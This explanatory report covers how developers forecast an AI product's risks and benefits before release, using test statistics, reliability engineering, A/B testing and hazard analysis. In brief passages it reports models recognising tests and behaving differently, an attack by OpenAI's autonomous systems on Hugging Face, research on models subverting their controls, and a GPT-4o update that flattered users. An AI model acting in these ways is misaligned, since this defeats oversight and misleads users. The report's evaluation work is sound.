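# Forecasting the Risks and Benefits of AI Products Before Release

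## What does it mean to forecast an AI product's risks and benefits?

Forecasting an AI product's risks and benefits means predicting, before its release, what will happen once people use it. Developers make such forecasts to decide whether to release a product, in what form and to whom. Release, also called deployment, covers any real use, whether by the public, selected customers or the company's own staff. Part of the work is measuring the software, but the rest concerns patients, employers, clinics and markets, which are much harder to test in advance.

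### Models, products, tests and forecasts

A model is only part of a product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a model as trained parameters (numbers set during training) and an architecture (the arrangement of calculations that uses those numbers). A system is the model plus other components, such as an interface that takes in what people type.

Suppose a company builds a phone assistant for health questions. It starts with a general-purpose language model, which can also draft emails and write computer code. It adds written instructions, a search tool for medical pages, a filter that detects descriptions of an emergency and shows the ambulance number, and a screen to type on. If another company put the same model into an app without the filter, that app would carry different risks. The firm that trained the model may know little about either app. NIST's *Framing Risk*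 (2023), part of the US standards institute's guidance on AI, warns that developers often lack information about how others will use their systems.

Suppose the health company's testers write 100 difficult questions about medicine doses, and the assistant answers 3 of them dangerously. This test result describes only those 100 questions. A forecast would be "in the first month after release, about 20 conversations in 100,000 will contain a dangerous answer about a dose". It specifies a population, a period and a quantity, so someone can later count the dangerous answers and check whether it was right. The test rate is 150 times the forecast rate, but they can both be right because the testers picked hard questions and most users ask easy ones.

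*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), a study from ChatGPT's maker OpenAI, gives three reasons why the usual pre-release evaluations reveal little about how often a failure will occur in real use. The tests may miss many of the ways people use a model, they deliberately favour hard or hostile prompts, and models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which is known as evaluation awareness. The paper still supports hard tests for stress-testing, because they show what a model does in situations that almost never arise in ordinary use.

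The right test depends on what the developer wants to know. For an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI tested for disallowed content at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because those account for the vast majority of use. It measured capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound on what the models can do. OpenAI reported both in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests.

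### Four things to forecast

The health company can forecast what its model will do, what will happen to users, what will happen to the wider public, and whether the whole is worth it. Each needs evidence that the one before does not supply. (The figures for the assistant are all invented.)

The figure of 20 dangerous answers per 100,000 conversations is a forecast of model behaviour. Developers call this kind of figure a misbehaviour rate, which is the share of responses or conversations in which the model does something they have defined as undesired. At a million conversations a month, this rate means 200 dangerous answers a month. To estimate the rate, the company can ask the candidate model (the new model being assessed) realistic questions and have doctors grade the replies.

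Grading replies does not show how many of the 200 users will fall ill, because some will notice that the dose looks odd and others will check with a pharmacist. If one in ten follows the advice, and one in twenty of those falls ill, the assistant makes one person ill each month. Estimating those two fractions requires a study of people, such as an experiment in which volunteers use the assistant to decide what to do about a described illness. Such a study may also reveal harms that no grader would find. For example, a user may leave out a symptom, get an answer that is correct for the symptoms they described, and stay at home when they need care. Forecasting benefits to users requires the same kind of evidence, because an accurate description of a stroke helps only if somebody reads it and calls an ambulance.

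The assistant can also affect people who never use it. If it persuades even a small share of its users to see a doctor, waiting times at local clinics may grow for everyone. If it reassures people too readily, infections may go untreated and spread. An experiment with 500 volunteers cannot detect either effect, because both depend on how many people in one place use the assistant at once. Comparing appointment records from districts with heavy and light use could reveal them, but those records will exist only after release. Until then, the company has to reason from comparable cases, such as the opening of telephone advice lines by health services.

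Even if the company knew to expect one person ill each month, 300 who see a doctor sooner, and two extra days of waiting at the clinic, it still would not know whether to release the assistant. It would need evidence about what the same people would have done without it. It would also have to decide how many earlier diagnoses outweigh one poisoning and whether non-users should wait longer so that users can benefit, and more data will not settle either question.

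In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind separated model, user and society into three layers of evaluation: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For example, a capability test can show that a system tends to produce false information, but whether anyone believes it depends on who uses the system and how clearly the application labels its output. Damage to public knowledge also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers. They borrowed the approach from safety engineering, which had moved away from inspecting components one at a time because components that work individually can still fail in combination. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once. None of the layers covers the net balance of risks and benefits, though Weidinger and colleagues insist that evaluation always involves value judgements.

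They also collected the safety evaluations they knew of in October 2023 and found that most were at the capability layer and few studied human interaction or systemic impact. That emphasis has changed slowly. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) still describes the dominant way of evaluating machine learning as offline and done before deployment.

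### Risk, marginal risk, residual risk and calibration

Risk has a standard definition. In the European Union's AI Act, as the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces it, risk is the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. NIST uses nearly the same formula but lets the consequences be good as well as bad. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them and add up the results:

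expected harm = (probability of harm 1 × severity of harm 1) + (probability of harm 2 × severity of harm 2) + …

If we measure severity in days of illness, a two-day stomach upset that strikes one user in 1,000 adds 0.002 days per user, and so does a twenty-day hospital stay that strikes one user in 10,000. Neither definition requires treating the two as equal, and a company may reasonably work harder to prevent the hospital stays. Multiplying frequency by severity also gives a result only as accurate as those two inputs, and nobody has observed a frequency for the gravest harms.

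Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. Suppose an AI assistant makes one user ill each month, but bad web pages would have made two ill if the same users had searched the web instead. The assistant's marginal risk is then minus one illness a month. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to focus on marginal risk, and to ask whether AI models pose risks beyond those society already accepts from technologies such as search engines. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first uses historical frequencies, past incidents and expert review to estimate each step of a harmful scenario without language models, then estimates how much the models add.

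The meaning of a forecast about an AI product depends heavily on the baseline it uses. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the nonprofit METR's comparison of twelve companies' policies, quotes several baselines. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world without generative AI. Both measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the AI than with the tools they already had, and both keep the baseline fixed. Some developers instead compare their models with competitors' current ones, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect when the baseline moves. If each of ten successive releases adds 5% to the risk left by the one before, no single increase looks alarming, but the total risk ends up 63%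 higher. European transport regulation also compares a new system with the existing one, but it requires the new system to be at least as good overall, so it allows no overall increase in risk.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. If the health company's product produces 20 dangerous answers per 100,000 and a filter catches 15 of them, the residual rate is 5 per 100,000. Even a low residual risk can be a high marginal risk if people had no dangerous source of advice before, so a developer has reason to report both.

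Calibration is agreement between forecasts and outcomes. A predicted rate can be checked against the rate later counted. Checking probabilities takes many forecasts, because about one in ten of all the events a forecaster gave a 10% chance should occur. Williams and colleagues distinguish calibration from two easier tests, which are whether the developer's list of misbehaviours missed an important kind and whether each known kind became more or less common as predicted. In their largest miss for the model GPT-5.4, they predicted 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000, using a method they had fixed before looking at the real figures, and later counted 35.2 per 100,000.

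### How a release proceeds

A typical release begins with a list of possible effects. Product teams know what the assistant is for and who it should help. Safety teams add what could go wrong, including what the AI Act calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as a teenager asking how many tablets are fatal. For severe harms, they write a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the system could lead to the harm.

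Safety teams then estimate how likely and how bad the listed harms are by running pre-release evaluations and red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the system fail. Product teams estimate the benefits, often from trials with early customers.

The developer then chooses safeguards and makes a second round of estimates with them in place. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of large AI developers, describes the two rounds as separate assessments by internal teams, one of the model's capabilities and one of the mitigations. The capability assessment determines how much the developer has to show in the mitigation assessment. In the GPT-5.6 update, neither model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and based on its assessment, OpenAI kept the safeguards it had already described for GPT-5.6. The health company might make its filter stricter, or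 stop the assistant from giving doses for children, and then test again to find the residual risk.

Executives decide whether to release a product. Nine of the twelve policies covered in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* include conditions for halting a planned deployment, mostly tied to severe harms. Executives have less guidance on everyday harms, and NIST expressly declines to prescribe how much risk an organisation should tolerate.

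In a staged release, a company gives access to progressively larger groups and watches for problems at each stage. It might start with its own staff, then add patients at three clinics, then one region. The company can find common faults in a small stage but is likely to miss rare ones. For example, if a failure occurs 20 times in 100,000 conversations and the clinics' patients hold 2,000, there will be 0.4 failures on average, so the company will most likely see none.

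Last, safety and product teams check the forecast against what happened, which is part of what the AI Act calls post-market monitoring. Williams and colleagues apply exactly the same measurement to real conversations as they used for the prediction, since changing the definition of "dangerous answer" would spoil the comparison. Even a good forecast can quickly become outdated. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that users adapt to a system and find uses nobody planned, and that many of the most consequential behaviours emerge only after deployment. The teams use what they find to update the list of effects for the next version.

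### Outside testers

Developers have a commercial interest in favourable forecasts and can overlook their own mistakes, so several bring in outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three arrangements. Some organisations run their own tests on early versions of a model, sometimes with its safeguards removed or with access to its written reasoning. Others review the company's methods, which suits experiments too large for an outsider to repeat. Specialists also try the model on tasks from their own field. Biologists, for example, judged how much it would help a novice compared with an expert. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors regardless of the result, and it reviews and approves what they publish.

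All of this mostly concerns what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The health company would learn little from an outside test of that kind about whether patients follow bad advice. OpenAI consults physicians on mental health and well-being through separate advisory groups.

Timing has been another weakness. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outside testers often saw only a model's final version, shortly before its public release. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that this is too late because some of the worst failures may occur while a company uses a model internally. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. Apollo's main example is an attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems carried out on Hugging Face, a company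 that hosts AI models. The behaviour arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

In autumn 2026 two developers began letting independent evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first embedded assessors. Apollo is assigning six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

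Critics said OpenAI's version was narrower than the access its chief executive had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objected that only two of the four groups seemed allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

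Deep access also does not guarantee that the public sees the evidence. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know how much of the assessment they have to take on trust.

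## How does this differ from ordinary product testing?

Ordinary software testing checks whether a program does what its designers specified. A forecast about an AI product also has to cover unspecified behaviour and unplanned uses. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because engineers of telephone networks and aircraft controls faced several of the same problems decades ago.

### Requirements, tests and oracles

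Software quality assurance aims to find a program's faults before customers do. It starts from requirements, which state what the program must do. Suppose a hospital orders a calculator for a medicine that doctors prescribe at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. One requirement is that the calculator shows 300 milligrams for a child who weighs 20 kilograms.

Programmers check this at several levels. A unit test runs one small piece of code by itself, so it might pass 20 to the multiplication routine and check that it returns 300. An integration test checks that the pieces work together, for example that the weight a nurse types reaches the routine unchanged. A regression test repeats earlier tests after someone changes the program, in case the change broke something. In an acceptance test, the hospital's nurses try the finished calculator and decide whether it does what the hospital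 ordered.

Each of these tests needs a way of knowing the right output, which testers call a test oracle. For the calculator, the oracle is a multiplication. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 work by William Howden and sort oracles by the source of the right answer, which may be a formal specification, an earlier version of the program, or the obvious fact that a program should not crash. Otherwise a person has to judge the output. This is common even for conventional programs, because most testers in industry have no formal specification. Kaner, in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, adds that oracles help testers make decisions but sometimes lead them to the wrong one.

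Now suppose a parent tells the health company's assistant that her son has a fever and weighs about 20 kilos, and asks what to give him. Thousands of replies would be acceptable, and a good one might ask about his age and other medicines before mentioning any dose. A simple calculation can't grade these replies, so the company needs doctors to do it, or another model that imitates the doctors' grading. Partial oracles, which check only some properties of a reply, still help. For example, a program can check that the dose stays the same when the parent gives the weight as 44 pounds instead, as it should, without knowing the right dose. Testers call this metamorphic testing, and they used it on conventional software long before chatbots.

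### Six assumptions that weaken

Conventional testing works best when six assumptions hold. All of them are weaker for a general-purpose language model.

| Assumption | Conventional program | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| The specification is complete | Requirements define the correct outputs | Nobody can list every acceptable reply |
| Output is repeatable | The same input usually gives the same output | The same question can get different replies |
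| Uses are foreseeable | Menus and forms limit what people can do | People can type anything |
| Testing does not change behaviour | Programs rarely detect a test | The model may recognise a test |
| Harm stays with customers | Faults mostly hurt the people who use the program | Effects can reach people who never use it |
| Faults can be patched | A programmer corrects the faulty code | Retraining can change unrelated behaviour |

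People can disagree about the specification even when they have the same data. US courts have used the COMPAS tool to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that its false alarm rates differed between Black and white defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair by another definition, under which a given score should correspond to the same likelihood of reoffending in every group. Vadlamani and colleagues use the dispute to show that an audit's result depends on the definition the auditor chooses. Regulations contain some definitions of fairness, but much safety research, they write, relies on the idea that "we know unsafe behavior when we see it". Engineers of conventional software face a milder version of this problem. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) advises them to state exactly what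 they claim about a system, since no system can be dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

The same test can give different results because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. The question about the feverish child might get a safe reply 98 times in 100 and a dangerous one twice. A tester who asks once will most likely see a safe reply and record a pass. The tester would have to ask about 150 times to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dangerous reply. Developers can turn off most of the randomness, but then they are testing a different product from the one people will use.

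Microsoft's chatbot Tay is an example of unforeseen use. Microsoft withdrew it within a day of its launch in 2016, after users led it to post racist messages.

Conventional products can react to tests too. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them, and the extra pollution on the road harmed people who had never bought a Volkswagen. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, so its developer may not know to look for this behaviour.

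If a dose calculator multiplies by 16 instead of 15, a programmer can find the line, correct it and rerun the regression tests. A language model has no such line to correct, so its developer can train it further, which may alter its replies on other subjects, or put an instruction or a filter around it. Vadlamani and colleagues point out that developers usually have to correct a released model too quickly to retrain it from scratch. A developer that has published the model's parameters for download cannot recall the copies.

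Engineers who build products on language models still borrow much from ordinary testing. GitHub's *How to evaluate LLMs before production* describes a system that reviews alerts about passwords and keys programmers accidentally left in their code. Many of these alerts are false alarms, and the team wanted to reduce them without missing too many real leaks. The team reran a fixed set of examples after every meaningful change, much like an integration test, and tried new instructions and new models separately before combining them. The system cut false alarms by 95% on those examples and kept missed leaks within a limit the team set beforehand.

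However, the team could not fully trust programmers' past decisions to supply the right answers, because someone who closed an alert might have replaced a real key, accepted the risk, or just needed to get on with other work. GitHub therefore treated the 95% as a good enough reason to start an experiment with real users, not as a prediction of its results.

### What a clean test run proves

Suppose the health company's assistant gives no dangerous answer in 10,000 test conversations. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03%, or 3,000 dangerous answers in 10 million conversations. The figure comes from the "rule of three". If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

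The derivation is short, and Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets it out. If each conversation fails with probability p, it succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent conversations all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives:

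n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

Doctors use the same rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had done keyhole operations on more than 30 patients and reported no deaths or complications. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without cutting a bile duct still cannot rule out a 3% risk of cutting one.

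The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but lowering the bound takes many more test conversations. To show with the same confidence that dangerous answers are rarer than one in a million, the company needs 3 million conversations without a dangerous answer. If one conversation does contain a dangerous answer, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and the company needs about 4.7 million conversations.

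The rule also has conditions, which O'Reilly's *Case Summary* lists: independent events, only two possible outcomes and a constant probability. Testers can easily break the first by reusing questions. Suppose the 10,000 conversations are really 100 questions asked 100 times each, and the assistant either always or never fails on a given question. Then the company has only 100 independent tests, and the upper bound is 3% instead of 0.03%.

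The bound applies after release only if the tests also resemble real use. Suppose the testers forgot to ask about children's doses, which come up in 1% of real conversations, and the assistant gets 5% of those conversations wrong. Then 10 million conversations will contain 5,000 dangerous answers, well above the apparent limit of 3,000 from the clean run. More tests of the same kind would not reveal the error.

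Grading mistakes also raise the upper bound on the rate of dangerous answers. If graders notice only half of the dangerous answers, a test of 10,000 answers in which they find none gives an upper bound of 0.06% instead of 0.03%.

### What reliability engineers already knew

Engineers tried to make tests resemble real use long before language models existed. *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (Musa, 1993) describes how to build an operational profile, a list of the things a system will do and the probability of each. Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, on StickyMinds, gives an example adapted from an AT&T service that forwarded phone calls and faxes. Fax calls made up 17% of expected use, so they received 85 of the 500 test cases. Testers then ran the cases in random order with the same probabilities, giving extra weight to operations where a failure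 would be especially serious.

The probabilities can come from an earlier release, a similar product or the business plan, which usually has to estimate use to predict profits. Musa considered even a rough profile much better than none. When AT&T applied these methods to a telephone switching system, customers reported a tenth as many problems and system testing took half as long. The comparison is between two releases of one product, so other improvements may have contributed, and Musa taught courses in the method.

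A phone service has a short list of operations, but people can ask a chatbot about anything, and what they ask changes as models improve. A developer can make testing closer to real use by replaying past conversations through a candidate model. This applies Musa's idea with a sample of real conversations instead of a list of operations.

Even with a perfect operational profile, testing cannot establish very low failure rates because it would take too long. Engineers set stricter targets for worse failures. A table by Musa in RIT's course slides, *SE 350 Software Process & Product Quality*, allows one failure in a thousand hours if it would cost $1,000, but only one in a billion hours if it would kill hundreds of people. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) calculates how long it would take to test for such a target,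 using a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.1 million years on average with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the 1.1 million years of testing shrink to 16 months. They thought this would rarely help with flight controls, which handle ten or more inputs a second. It does help with chatbots, because a developer can run thousands of conversations at once on separate machines, which makes 3 million test conversations feasible. They also warned that checking an answer can take much longer than producing it. If a doctor needs two minutes to grade each reply, 3 million replies will take 100,000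 hours, or about 50 years of full-time work. Automatic graders remove that delay, but then the bound depends on how many failures the graders miss.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should expect after watching it run without failure for t₀ hours. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is:

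t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 and a 9% chance of lasting another 10,000. Anyone who claims much better odds is relying on beliefs they held before the test, and has to justify them some other way.

A good record with earlier products is one possible justification, but it adds less than developers might hope. If a company's first five products all met their reliability target, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives the sixth a 6/7 chance (about 86%) of meeting it too. Even this estimate assumes that the sixth product is similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are. A developer faces the same difficulty when it cites its last model's good safety record as evidence about a more capable one.

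Fixing faults does not solve the problem either. Testers tend to find the most frequent faults first, so the remaining faults take longer to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault worse than the old one, so engineers cannot assume that failure-free hours from before the fix still count as evidence of reliability. Retraining a language model is a much larger change than most fixes, so its developer has even less reason to rely on earlier test results.

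*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) revisits the debate after 20 years. Littlewood and Strigini found that their basic message still held. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so the number of tests mattered less, and the main doubts were now about whether the testing equipment and the oracle could be trusted. They also explained that the lowest failure rate testing can support depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing someone will pay for, rejecting a common reading of their work that this limit is fixed.

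Safety-critical industries already check more than whether software meets its specification. Aircraft and medical device makers have to carry out a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a system could hurt someone, trace the causes and reduce the risk. The maker of an insulin pump has to consider a flat battery, a patient who presses a button twice and a nurse who misreads the screen, even if every line of code is correct. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, covers foreseeable misuse and requires manufacturers to keep collecting information after sale. An AI developer's forecast is therefore more like an insulin pump's safety file than a photo app's test report. The pump's hazards are easier to list, though, because it has only one purpose.

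These industries have not fully solved the problem of very rare failures either. Some aircraft equipment has to fail less than once in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini objected that DO-178B, the software standard of the time, let manufacturers show that they had followed good development practice instead of proving that they had reached that rate. They argued that good practice does not guarantee such reliability. They wrote in 1993 that if nobody can show that a system is safe enough, society can decide not to use it, or openly accept a higher risk.

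### Testing on real users

Companies that run websites can also find out what a change will do by trying it on some of their users. In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to the old version (A) or the new one (B) and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, any difference too large to be a coincidence must come from the change.

These tests can detect very small effects on common behaviour. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes a plan to add three shopping offers to the MSN home page, which the advertising team expected to bring in tens of thousands of dollars a day. Microsoft showed the new page to 5% of US visitors for 12 days. Clicks on the page fell by only 0.35%, but the lost clicks were worth more than the expected revenue, so Microsoft dropped the idea.

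The two groups have to be tested at the same time. In another MSN test, the new version beat the old by about 2% over the same two weeks. If the team had instead compared the new version's second week with the old version's first, it would have measured an 11% improvement, mostly because of other differences between the weeks.

A/B tests also provide an unusually large record of how well product teams predict benefits, because a team normally builds a feature only if it expects the feature to help. Kohavi and colleagues found that about a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the measure they were meant to improve, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, collected success rates from several companies:

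| Company or product | Ideas that improved their target measure |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% |
| Bing | 15% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% |
| Airbnb search | 8% |

The companies may count successes differently, and teams may test mainly the ideas they are unsure about. Kohavi and colleagues doubted that this choice of ideas had a large effect, since Amazon commonly tested every new feature and still had a success rate below 50%. Even when few ideas succeed, the total benefit can be large. According to AB Tasty's *1000 Experiments Club*, 20 of 250 ideas for improving Airbnb's search helped, and together those 20 raised the share of visitors who booked by 6%.

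People do no better when they only have to pick the winner. Kohavi and colleagues gave Microsoft staff a quiz about eight past A/B tests, with three possible outcomes for each, and offered a polo shirt for six correct answers. Over 200 people entered and nobody won. They averaged 2.3 correct answers, while random guessing would average 2.7. The quiz was meant to show colleagues how unreliable their intuition was, so the organisers may have chosen surprising cases.

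Some apparent successes are also flukes. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer calculate that if only 10% of a company's ideas really work, about 22% of its statistically significant improvements will be false, even in well-designed tests. The problem is worse in small tests, and they give a rough formula for how many users each group needs:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here δ is the smallest change worth detecting and σ² is the variance of the measure. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). If 3.7% of visitors buy something, detecting a 10% relative change in that share takes about 42,000 visitors in each group.

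Detecting rare harms takes far more conversations. The health company's assistant makes one person ill per million conversations. To detect a new version that doubles this rate, the formula requires at least 16 million conversations in each group. At a million conversations a month across both groups, the test would take 32 months, and the new version would make extra people ill during that time. A/B tests are therefore much better at measuring everyday benefits than rare harms, and a company that relies on them will tend to have better evidence for releasing a product than against it.

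Slow effects are also easy to miss. Most Bing experiments last a week or two, according to Kohavi's *Lessons from Running A/B/n Tests for 12 years*. An assistant that gradually makes people less willing to see a doctor will look harmless over that period. Bing partly deals with this by keeping 10% of users out of all experiments and changing that group only once a year. Comparing that group with other users can reveal the combined long-term effect of many changes, but not which one caused it.

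An A/B test also measures only what the company chose to count. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o did well in A/B tests, but the company later withdrew it because it flattered users.

Companies can test a new version without exposing users to it by doing a shadow run, in which the new version receives a copy of each real request and only testers see its output. This gives a realistic mix of questions and can reveal crashes, delays and bad answers, but it cannot show what users would do with the answers. Long conversations are also a problem, because the user's second message responds to what the old version said. For example, if the new version answers a parent's question by asking for the child's age, the shadow run won't contain the parent's reply.

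A limited launch, the first step of a staged release, shows how people respond to a product. But the first users are often volunteers, keener and more skilled than later users, and there are too few of them to produce the effects of widespread use, such as longer queues at clinics.

Even a very large A/B test can miss effects on other people. Suppose half the patients in a city get the assistant, many of them decide to see a doctor, and the average wait for an appointment rises by two days. Patients without the assistant wait just as long as those with it, so the test shows no effect on waiting times. The company could instead give the assistant to whole towns chosen at random and compare waiting times between towns. But it would then be comparing perhaps 40 towns instead of half a million patients, and only a large effect would stand out from the ordinary differences between towns.

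## How do developers identify possible harms and benefits?

A forecast can cover only the possible effects a team has identified. For example, a company will measure waiting times at clinics only if somebody has thought that its product might change them. Most teams list possible effects in an impact assessment, a form that records what the product is for, whom it could affect and how. Some also carry out the kind of hazard analysis used by makers of aircraft and medical devices.

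### Filling in an impact assessment

Microsoft wrote its *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022) for its own teams and then published it. Suppose the health company uses this form for its assistant.

The team first lists the system's intended uses, stating who will use it, for what and where. For example, "parents at home checking the dose of a children's medicine" is an intended use, while "answers health questions" is a feature. The team then completes the next part of the form for each use, which is manageable for a dose checker but unworkable for a general-purpose model.

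For each use, the team lists the people affected, with one column for benefits and another for harms. Parents might get an answer at three in the morning, but they might also be told the wrong dose. Pharmacists might get fewer routine questions but more worried customers. People who never use the app might wait longer for an appointment. The team also notes which groups could get worse service, such as parents who write in a second language.

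The team then describes possible misuse, deliberate or accidental, and predictable failures, including false alarms and missed cases. It also answers three yes-or-no questions about "sensitive uses", on whether the product could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or affect human rights. For a health assistant, the answer to the injury question is yes.

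Finally, the team copies all the harms into a summary table and suggests a remedy for each. The form has no such table for benefits and no space to record how likely or severe each harm is. A manager who reads only the summary therefore won't see the benefits or which harms matter most.

NIST's guidance fills both gaps. The "Map" function in its *AI RMF Core* (2023) lists what an organisation should know before it first decides whether to go ahead, including the potential benefits, the losses from errors, financial or otherwise, and the likelihood and size of each effect, good or bad. NIST suggests estimating these from expected use, similar systems, public incident reports and feedback from outsiders. Its playbook also suggests considering whether something other than AI would do the job better, which for the dose checker might be a chart printed on the bottle. The guidance is voluntary,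 and NIST is revising it.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42005, *AI system impact assessment* (2025), also has a clause on benefits and harms, another on failures and foreseeable misuse, and an example form. The standard's final draft (2025) defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the developer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable behaviour of intended users", including children and elderly people. A grandfather who types his own weight instead of the child's is misusing the assistant in this sense, even though he means no harm. Under the draft, organisations should also repeat the assessment before they change the system, its users or its purpose. ISO and IEC also published a technical report, *Beneficial AI systems* (2025), on how to measure an AI system's value and when to evaluate its benefits.

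A team can complete such a form and still overlook a lot. In 2024 New Zealand's innovation agency, Callaghan Innovation, used Microsoft's template to assess GovGPT, a pilot chatbot that answered questions about government services. The completed form, Whitman, Atkinson and Garland's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment for Project GovGPT*, describes the chatbot's surroundings as "simple", the option for systems with limited inputs and few surprises, although anyone in New Zealand could type anything into it. The team also answered no to a sensitive-use question about access to welfare benefits and services, even though one of the chatbot's suggested questions was about which benefits a business owner could get.

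Whitman and colleagues also wrote that the public might use the answers to make decisions about their families and businesses. Yet they marked Microsoft's rules for systems that inform decisions as not applicable, because users should not treat the answers as advice. Earlier pages of the form mention wrong answers and defamatory output, but the summary lists only biased information as a harm. The agency withheld the table of benefits and harms when it released the form under New Zealand's freedom of information law. The released copy has no signatures, so it may be a draft.

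Researchers have rarely tested how well these forms work. *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), which noted this gap, asked teams in a classroom to complete one of three prominent forms for an imaginary video chatbot, designed either for general use or for interviewing job candidates. The study concluded that the forms can help people imagine harms and ways to reduce them. It could not check whether the teams imagined the right ones, because nobody released the chatbots.

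### Structured hazard analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) gives a team more guidance than a blank list of harms. Engineers go through a product part by part and ask how each part could fail, why, what would follow and what would limit the damage. For example, the health assistant's emergency filter could miss a heart attack because the user writes "my chest feels funny". The user would then see no ambulance number, and the only safeguard left would be the model's own advice.

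Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 on three scales and multiply the scores:

risk priority number = severity × frequency × difficulty of detection

If a missed heart attack scores 10 for severity, 3 for frequency and 6 for difficulty of detection, multiplying the scores gives 180. A clumsy greeting that every user sees and no test detects might score 2, 10 and 10, for a total of 200. Teams should still fix the missed heart attack first, so sensible ones review severe failures separately, whatever their total.

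FMEA works best when harm comes from a broken part. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed, also covers harm that occurs when every part works as designed. It has four steps:

1. The team names the losses it wants to prevent, such as a user's death, and the conditions that could lead to them.
2. It draws a diagram of who or what controls what, including people.
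3. It takes each control action and asks what would happen if the action were missing, unwanted, badly timed, or too short or long.
4. It works out how each of these could come about.

The action "show the ambulance number" could go wrong in several ways. The assistant might not show the number to someone having a stroke. It might show it for every headache, so that users learn to ignore it. It might show it only after six follow-up questions, or remove it as soon as the user types again. In the headache case, the filter may be working as its designers specified, so a search for broken parts would probably miss the problem.

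*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes several related methods. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" to each feature of a system. For example, the team might apply "more" to the length of a conversation and ask what the assistant does when a lonely user talks to it for six hours. In a fishbone analysis, the team starts with an outcome, such as a poisoned child, and works backwards to possible causes.

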